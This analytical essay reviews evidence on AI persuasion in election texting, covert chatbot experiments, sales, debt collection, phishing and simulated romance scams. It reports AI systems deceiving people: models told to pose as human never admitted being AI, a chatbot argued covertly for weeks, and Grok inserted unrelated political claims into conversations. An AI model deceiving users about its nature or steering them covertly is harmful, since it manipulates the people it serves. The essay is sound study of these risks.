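A person usually writes and sends the first political text, and AI takes over if the voter replies. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, the head of one supplier, Convos, promises an answer within 30 seconds in any language. Others in the industry worry that AI will make false statements in a candidate's name, or doubt that it can help a medium voters already dislike. A woman in Cleveland told NPR that she received up to five political texts a day and found them very annoying.

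California and North Dakota require campaigns to say in the first message that the voter is dealing with a virtual assistant. This disclosure may not make the conversation less persuasive. In a 2025 study, Chen and colleagues had Claude introduce itself as an AI to some participants and as a human to others, and the persuasive effect was the same. The participants had already agreed to talk, so the experiment could not show whether disclosure would stop people from replying to a text.

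Before a Wisconsin Supreme Court election in April 2026, the group Defend Our Courts texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Its chatbot argued for Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate, who won easily. Just over 10,000 people replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor's victory doesn't show whether the texts worked, because nobody knows how the same voters would have behaved without them.

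### The arithmetic of reach

In one midterm campaign, 1.7 per cent of the voters targeted by a chatbot replied, according to Tadepalli, who takes the figure from CBS News. In the experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran against canvassers and debaters, AI moved people by 13.9 points on a 100-point scale. If everyone who replied moved that far and nobody else moved at all, the average shift over all the targets would be

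0.017 × 13.9 ≈ 0.24 points.

The 13.9 points came from paid volunteers in Britain who discussed a policy for a median of 14 minutes, while the 1.7 per cent came from Americans who received a text from a campaign. Attitude points also don't directly measure votes. Someone whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 34 will probably still vote against them, while someone who moves from 49 to 51 may switch.

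The result may well be too high. Only 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. If the 13.9-point shift occurred only among them, the average would fall to between 0.02 and 0.05. People who answer political texts may also be unusually interested in politics and have firmer views than the volunteers.

Other attempts to start conversations had similarly little success:

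| Method | Approached | Response | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts before the Wisconsin court election | 1.1 million people | Over 10,000 replied | About 0.9% |
| Texts sent by the firm Vector Political in 2026 | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| Online advertisement offering $1 to talk to an AI | 8,253 people | 102 wrote at least once | 1.2% |

A partner at Vector Political told NPR that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond to its texts. That rate is hard to reconcile with the firm's own totals, unless the firm sends each person several texts or many replies never become conversations.

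The last row of the table comes from a small trial often used to illustrate the problem. *Science* described the trial in an August 2026 feature on AI persuasion, which Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026) summarises in Chinese. According to that summary, Yale researchers offered 8,000 people on Facebook a dollar to discuss politics with an AI, and 73 held a conversation of at least two rounds.

Chen and colleagues first reported the trial in their 2025 study. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 102 wrote to the chatbot at least once and 73 wrote at least twice. By either count, about 99 in 100 did not take up the offer. Many of them may have scrolled past the advertisement without reading it, so the trial does not show how many people would refuse if someone asked them directly.

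The purpose of the trial was to estimate what AI persuasion would cost a campaign, using

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ lasting change in support.

The advertisements and gift cards cost $264.35 for the 102 conversations, and running the model added about 5 cents per conversation, for a total of $2.64 each. In the same researchers' experiments, support was still about 5 percentage points higher after a month. Dividing the cost per conversation by 0.05 gives $53 per persuaded voter. Counting only the 73 people who wrote twice would raise this to about $73. Recruiting people without payment cost $74 per persuaded voter, and recruiting them through a website for paid research participants cost $48.

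The estimate for ordinary video advertisements was $100. Simon cites this comparison to show how cheap persuasion has become, but Chen and colleagues arrived at it by assuming that a chatbot would be as effective in a real campaign as in their experiments, while a video would have only 1 per cent of its experimental effect. The median guess of the 12 experts they had asked was 14 per cent, which would lower the cost of persuading a voter by video to about $7, far less than by chatbot.

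Cheap conversations are also of limited use if few people want them. The research website had about 110,000 active American users, enough for perhaps 5,500 votes. Showing the $1 offer to half of all American adults might produce 57,000 votes. That would be a small share of the national electorate, but enough to matter if the votes fell in a few close states.

### A chatbot that people already use

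A company that runs a popular chatbot could try to persuade voters without recruiting anyone. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed at once, but they might miss a subtler attempt.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert AI persuasion on 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. They built a chatbot service and paid participants to use it for four weeks to get used to it. Then, for eight weeks in August and September 2026, the chatbot argued against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally, while other users had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of those with the ordinary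 chatbot had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The one-point change in support was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers say the 0.034 is similar to the effect of campaign advertisements on how favourably people see a candidate.

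Reach was again a problem. Even though basic income is relevant to jobs, money and AI, 40 per cent of users in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered it. The figure would have been higher if the team hadn't added an economics news story and suggested topics when it saw how rarely the subject arose. But lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. The treatment raised the share of users who met the intended arguments by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those it reached was about

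0.034/0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

That is still only a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. Low exposure therefore explains about a twofold difference, and something else explains the remaining fivefold difference.

Part of the gap is probably due to how much users read about basic income. The sentences that named it came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words in the open one. Timing may also matter, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while weeks might have passed between a user's last hidden argument and the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of that survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14. That is still well below 0.36, and the team chose this comparison after seeing the data.

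A company could make its chatbot argue more often or more forcefully. But even with this restrained version, users were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. They knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive content, which may have made them more alert than ordinary customers. The team also changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train the model itself to persuade.

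Hidden persuasion about an election might be harder still, because people rarely raise the subject. About 0.7 per cent of conversations on the service during the eight weeks concerned the midterms. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when elections or voting came up in about 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude, and people asked for advice on how to vote in about 0.01 per cent.

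A study reported in NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* found that chatbots explained the Republican economic message more coherently than the Democratic one. It suggested that models reproduce a party's argument better when the party makes it consistently across its campaign material, official records and press coverage. A campaign could therefore influence what chatbots tell voters without running its own chatbot, although the study did not measure whether this changed anyone's opinions.

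### Does laboratory persuasion carry over?

Tadepalli argues that AI has not changed many voters' minds. He sees persuasion as a rare chance to test whether AI's progress on tasks with clear answers extends to vaguer ones, because laboratory results can be compared with real events. His evidence includes the weak midterm advertisements, the low reply rates and the poor record of foreign influence operations, but he finds the election results most compelling. Republicans paid for most of the AI advertising, so if it had changed many minds, they should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

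Polling errors can't be used to isolate the effect of AI, because they also depend on who answers surveys, who turns out to vote and how undecided people choose. If these other factors made the polls underestimate Democrats by 4.5 points, and AI won the Republicans half a point at the last moment, the error would be four points. It would be the same if AI had no effect and the other factors caused a four-point error. Any opinions AI changed before the last polls would already be counted in them. Democrats and their allies, including Parsi and the Wisconsin group, also used AI.

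The results make a very large effect unlikely. If AI advertising had moved voters by ten points, only enormous errors elsewhere could have hidden it. But based on how many voters the ads reach, the expected effect is only a fraction of a point, which a four-point error could easily hide.

Suppose conversations won over 5 per cent of the 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin. That is 500 votes, or about 0.05 percentage points among the 1.1 million who received a text. Even a perfect experiment would need nearly 16 million voters in each group to detect an effect that small, by the formula for comparing two persuaders with a standard deviation of 50 points for a yes-or-no choice. The lack of visible evidence from the midterms is therefore to be expected whether the chatbots persuaded nobody or a few hundred people.

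A campaign could get an answer far more cheaply by assigning people at random after they reply. Half would talk to a chatbot that argues for the candidate, and half to one that gives only neutral information, such as polling times. To detect a five-point difference between the groups, the campaign would need to learn the voting choices of about 1,600 people in each. The Wisconsin campaign had enough replies to attempt this.

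The experiment by Velez and colleagues supports Tadepalli's conclusion better than the polls do, but it doesn't support all of his explanation. He suggests that people who volunteer for experiments hold weak opinions. Velez and colleagues tried hidden and open persuasion on the same pool of volunteers, and the open version was ten times as effective, so differences in how firmly people held their views cannot explain that gap. They may explain why volunteers are easier to persuade than everyone else.

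Linch, a writer at the research organisation Forethought, rates current AI as worse at persuasion than the median professional, partly because he counts winning attention as part of persuasion. Simon treats winning attention as a separate obstacle, which would hinder a useful public health campaign as much as a propagandist. Much of their apparent disagreement is about what counts as persuasion, since both accept that AI does very well once a conversation begins.

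They would differ in practice if more capable models became much better at starting conversations. The campaign figures offer little support for this so far. A voter usually decides whether to answer a text before the AI has written anything, so the AI's skill in argument cannot affect that decision. An AI could write better opening messages, but they would compete for attention with messages from every other campaign that had the same tools.

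Better models may also do little to increase persuasion once a voter replies. Robb Willer, a Stanford sociologist who has studied AI persuasion since 2022, thinks people's susceptibility may already be closer to its maximum than its minimum, according to Huxiu. If he is right, a campaign has more to gain from raising its reply rate than from using a more persuasive chatbot. Raising the rate from 1.7 to 3.4 per cent would double the average shift from 0.24 to 0.47 points, the same gain as doubling the effect of every conversation.

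## Selling, collecting debts and running scams

Commerce and fraud are useful for testing whether AI can persuade people other than paid volunteers. The people contacted have not signed up for an experiment, and some have good reason to refuse. Companies that sell by phone or chase late payments also soon learn whether persuasion worked, because they can see who pays, while a campaign that texts voters rarely finds out.

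### The price of admitting to being a machine

The best-known sales experiment, *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), predates today's chatbots. It randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to human callers or a chatbot for structured phone calls offering a loan renewal on attractive terms. The chatbot told only some customers that it was a machine.

The undisclosed chatbot sold as well as proficient staff and four times as well as inexperienced staff. When customers learned at the start that the caller was a machine, purchases fell by about 80 per cent. If inexperienced staff sold to 5 customers in 100, the undisclosed chatbot would sell to 20 and the disclosed one to about 4, slightly fewer than the inexperienced staff.

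The chatbot was equally capable whether or not customers were told what it was, so sales fell because of what customers believed. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and judged it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Disclosure reduced sales less when it came later in the call or when the customer had used AI before. Luo adds in the Fox School of Business' *Chatbots can help improve sales* (2020) that sales can fall just as far if customers work out for themselves that they are talking to a robot.

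### Sales agents that use language models

In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report an experiment on a large international shopping site in September and October 2023. It covered 44,614 customers who had sent a question before buying. Some received answers from a chatbot, and the rest received a standard message that no help was available. The chatbot raised sales by 16.3 per cent.

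That figure mostly measures the benefit of getting any answer at all. The chatbot sold 3.7 per cent more than human staff, but the margin of error runs from about 6 per cent less to 14 per cent more. When people took over the questions the chatbot couldn't resolve, sales were 11.5 per cent higher than with human staff alone, though the evidence for that gain is weak.

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a newer and much larger test, this one of a sales agent called Javo. Tannenbaum's company made Javo by training an open language model on 4.6 million commercial conversations. The model first learned to write the seller's next message, then to prefer messages that had led towards a sale over those sent at a similar point in other conversations where the customer then stalled or left.

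Between May and September 2026, an experiment on 100 websites, including those of furniture shops, hotels and language schools, randomly divided 14.8 million visitors into groups. One group could chat with the AI agent Javo, another could chat with GPT-5.2 using the same tools, and a third had no agent. On 20 of the sites, a fourth group could chat with the usual human staff. Both AI agents introduced themselves as AI.

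When staff were also on duty, 11.26 per cent of visitors who wrote to Javo went on to buy or book, compared with 11.20 per cent of those who wrote to a person. A conversation cost 6 cents with Javo and $3.40 with a person. Across all the sites, people who wrote to Javo were 21.6 per cent more likely to buy, book or become a promising sales lead than those who wrote to GPT-5.2.

Tannenbaum concludes that Javo does not sell meaningfully worse than staff. His paper's plan sets the largest acceptable shortfall at 10 per cent, but its results give it as 7 per cent. The conclusion holds either way, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5 per cent worse to 6 per cent better. However, the company was testing its own product, and Tannenbaum does not report that the study was registered or that anyone independent checked the statistics.

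Revenue per visitor was 10.0 per cent higher with Javo than with no agent, and 16.9 per cent higher than with GPT-5.2. Taken at face value, these figures mean that offering GPT-5.2 cut revenue by about 6 per cent compared with offering no agent (1.100/1.169 ≈ 0.94). The margins of error are wide enough to allow for no effect, but even that would be surprising, because an older chatbot clearly raised sales in Fang and colleagues' experiment.

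The comparison with staff also has a weakness that more data would not fix. Before writing anything, visitors could see whether a person or a machine would answer, so those who disliked chatbots could ignore Javo and not be counted among the customers it failed to persuade.

If Javo's lead over GPT-5.2 is real, it is one of the clearer successes for training a model on records of persuasion. Imitating past successes had not clearly helped Hackenburg and colleagues' political chatbots or the Zurich team's Reddit accounts. Javo had far more examples and also learned from messages that failed. In 82 per cent of conversations, it found out what customers needed before recommending anything, about as often as human staff did and well above GPT-5.2's 61 per cent. In the policy game, o3 had often failed because it skipped this step.

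### Collecting late payments

Unlike customers who write to a shop, who are probably already thinking of buying, borrowers who have missed a payment usually don't want to hear from the lender. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared human and AI callers at a large Chinese online lender, using debts that fell overdue in 2021 and 2022. The AI was much simpler than a modern language model. It sorted each reply into one of seven categories and answered from a script, in a voice that was easy to recognise as synthetic.

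Each month, the lender randomly selected a tenth of the larger debts owed by borrowers who had fallen behind for the second time. The AI called half of these borrowers from the second to the fifth day after the due date, and human callers took over on the sixth. Human callers contacted the other half throughout.

The lender's rules also created a natural experiment. Debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less outstanding stayed with the AI almost permanently, while people took over slightly larger ones by the sixth day. Borrowers who owe 299 yuan and 301 yuan should be very similar, so comparing them shows the effect of leaving a case with the AI.

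Choi and colleagues measured the share of the overdue amount that the lender recovered. They discounted later payments at 24 per cent a year, so 100 yuan paid a month late counts as about 98. The table shows how many percentage points less the lender recovered than in the comparison group.

| Time after the due date | AI called first, people from day 6 | AI kept the case (small debts) |
|---|---|---|
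| Day 2 | 9 | 4 |
| Day 5 | 12 | – |
| Day 10 | 2 | – |
| Day 30 | 0.8 | 9 |
| About a year | 0.7 | 5 |

Human callers made up most of the shortfall within days of taking over, but never all of it. The remaining 0.7 percentage points came to only about 8 yuan (little more than a dollar) on the lender's average overdue payment of 1,128 yuan.

Having the AI call first also made borrowers more likely to miss later payments. Among borrowers whom only people had called, 60 per cent missed their next monthly payment. The rate was 2.3 percentage points higher among those the AI had called first, and it was still 1.3 points higher at the twelfth payment.

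Borrowers first called by a person at a weekend, or by a newer member of staff, also paid less at first, but they caught up within days. Choi and colleagues therefore suspect that contact with a machine does a particular kind of harm. They acknowledge that even the weaker human callers were far better than the AI, so an equally ineffective person might have done the same damage.

AI calls cost almost nothing, so deducting salaries narrows the gap between AI and human callers. On the smallest debts, the AI's remaining disadvantage was no longer statistically significant after about eight months. On larger debts, weighted by the sums involved, starting with the AI still brought in slightly less money after a year.

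### Why a promise to a machine binds less

The AI and the human callers both tried to get borrowers to promise to pay, because people dislike breaking promises. In the first call that a borrower answered, the AI obtained a promise 21 percentage points less often than the human callers did. Promises made to the AI were also less strongly associated with payment. Borrowers who made a promise to a person were 25 points more likely to pay that day than borrowers who spoke to a person and promised nothing. The difference was 13 points among borrowers who spoke to the AI.

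Choi and colleagues draw on earlier research for two possible reasons. People may feel that they have no moral duties towards a machine, so a promise to one creates little obligation. Even if they do feel some obligation, breaking the promise may be less unpleasant when no other person witnesses it. A borrower who breaks a promise to a human caller may imagine that caller's disappointment.

The promise figures cannot prove this, because borrowers chose whether to promise. Human callers also accepted promises to pay by the end of the next day, while the AI insisted on the same day. But the later deadline should have weakened the link between a promise to a person and payment on the day of the call, and that link was still stronger than for promises to the AI.

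The AI did worse partly because it was less skilled. Its conversations were 31 seconds shorter than those of human callers at the same time of day, although borrowers were no more likely to hang up in the first ten seconds. It also waited longer between calls, which may account for 1.7 of the 9 points it lost on the first day. Upgrades to its speech recognition improved its results, but there was no sign that they reduced the lasting damage.

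The AI was both scripted and obviously artificial, so the experiment can't separate the effect of what it did badly from the effect of what borrowers thought of it. Another pair of field experiments suggests that borrowers' opinion of the AI matters. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports that AI agents which did not disclose that they were AI collected 49 to 94 per cent more than human staff when they were friendly to borrowers who were slightly late and stern with those who were repeatedly late. With the wrong instructions, the AI did worse than people because it followed those instructions without wavering.

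The two studies used different software, so the contrast between them is only suggestive. A direct test would use the same AI caller for everyone and vary only what borrowers are told about it, as Luo and colleagues did for sales. If the contrast is caused by what borrowers believe about the caller, better synthetic voices may not help lenders for long. Choi and colleagues point out that once nobody can tell AI callers from human ones, people may assume that every caller is a machine and cooperate less with humans too.

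### Phishing and simulated romance scams

Fraudsters have no reason to tell people they are dealing with software, and complying with a fraudster's request always harms the target. Researchers cannot ethically defraud anyone, so they measure whether people take a harmless action that resembles the first step of a fraud.

In phishing, an attacker sends a deceptive message to get someone to open a link or give away information. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent test emails to 101 people, mostly from universities. The participants had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails but did not know the study was about phishing.

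| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Generic spam | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI | 54% |
| AI with human corrections | 56% |

The AI did far better than generic spam, but it is less certain that it matched the experts. With about 25 people in each group, the true difference between AI and experts could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, whereas the AI wrote a separate one for each person. The result therefore shows more about how automation makes individual emails affordable than about who writes more persuasively.

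Clicking a link is also a small step compared with handing over a password, and participants who expected marketing emails may have been less wary than usual. AI can also help targets by filtering out phishing emails before anyone reads them. One of the models Heiding and colleagues tested as a filter caught 97 per cent of 363 phishing emails without wrongly flagging any of 18 legitimate ones.

Romance scammers spend weeks building trust through messages before pressing the victim to put money into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) simulated the trust-building stage with seven days of platonic conversation. Each of 22 participants texted with two partners, believing both were human. One was a university employee with six hours of training, and the other was an AI.

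Participants reported trusting the AI more than their human partner (P = 0.007) and sent it at least 70 per cent of their messages. Several described it as an unusually good listener. On the last day, the AI and the human each asked participants to install a harmless app, and 46 per cent did so for the AI, compared with 18 per cent for the human.

Those percentages correspond to 10 people who complied with the AI and 4 who complied with the human. Whether the difference is statistically significant depends on how many complied with both. P is about 0.03 if all 4 who complied with the human also complied with the AI, and about 0.18 if none did. The two partners also recommended different apps for different reasons. The evidence that the AI won more trust is therefore stronger than the evidence that it could get people to act on that trust.

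The human partners did this as part of their ordinary jobs and were not professional fraudsters, while the AI could keep up small talk indefinitely. The study also required participants to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so it couldn't show whether strangers would have replied to the AI at all.

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, many of them trafficking victims. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used AI every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a fully automated scam. The main obstacle was that forced labour was still cheaper than running the models.

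### Disclosure, lasting contact and self-interest

The table sets the results side by side according to what people knew and what agreeing cost them.

| Case | Did people know it was a machine? | Cost of agreeing | AI compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan sales calls, undisclosed | No | Taking an attractive loan | Equal to skilled staff |
| Loan sales calls, disclosed | Yes | Taking an attractive loan | Far worse than skilled staff |
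| Website sales (Javo) | Yes | Price of the purchase | About equal |
| Debt calls, synthetic voice | Probably | An overdue payment | Worse |
| Debt collection, undisclosed | No | An overdue payment | Better with a suitable tone |
| Phishing test | No | Nothing in the test | About equal |
| Simulated romance scam | No | Installing a harmless app | Better than briefly trained staff |

AI did clearly worse than skilled people only where the other person knew, or could easily tell, that it was a machine. Javo is the exception, perhaps because visitors to a website chose to write to it, whereas people don't ask for sales or debt calls and may be looking for a reason to hang up. Disclosure also made no difference in Chen and colleagues' political conversations, whose participants had agreed to talk. People may also have grown used to chatbots since 2019, which would fit Luo and colleagues' finding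 that experience with AI softened the reaction to disclosure. None of the newer sales experiments compared disclosed with undisclosed agents, so it is unknown how much of the 80 per cent penalty for disclosure remains.

California and the European Union now have disclosure rules for such systems, so the answer matters to honest businesses. Criminals will ignore those rules, and the models offered little protection in 2025. Gressel and colleagues found that three leading models, when instructed to pose as human, never admitted being AI, even when asked directly. The rules may therefore make AI less persuasive for law-abiding sellers without restraining the people most likely to do harm.

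Frey and Osborne expected long relationships to resist automation, and the evidence is mixed. The automated debt calls damaged borrowers' relations with the lender for at least a year, but the caller was a crude machine that many borrowers must have recognised as one. In the romance study, participants' trust in a machine they believed was human was high after a week. One said after the reveal, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." But a week is a short time for a friendship, and the trust depended on deception.

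Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. These cases come closer to that situation than most. Sales are a poor test, since a buyer may be glad of the purchase, and customers did not return more goods after dealing with Javo. Repaying a debt is painful, but it may well be in the borrower's interest because it stops late fees and protects their credit record. Only the fraud studies imitate plainly harmful requests, and the researchers had to remove the harm from them.

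The remaining evidence from phishing mildly supports the prediction, because AI only tied with experts. The romance study counts mildly against it, because AI beat the human partners, although their six hours of training hardly made them experts. In both studies, the targets did not know that the request resembled a harmful one, so neither shows that AI can persuade people to accept a loss they expect.

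The prediction also compares only success per attempt, but the harm from fraud depends on the number of attempts too. An AI that only matches a skilled fraudster can write to many more people at little extra cost. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large.

Scam gangs still wanted a person to ask victims for money when Gressel and colleagues interviewed insiders. According to those insiders, low-level workers, who make up about 87 per cent of the staff, find victims and win their trust. Senior specialists then take over to extract the money, a stage the insiders considered too important to leave to software. This division of labour partly reflects the need to manage fake investments and launder the proceeds. Nobody has measured whether the specialists are more persuasive than a current model, but the gangs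 have a strong financial incentive to make the right choice.
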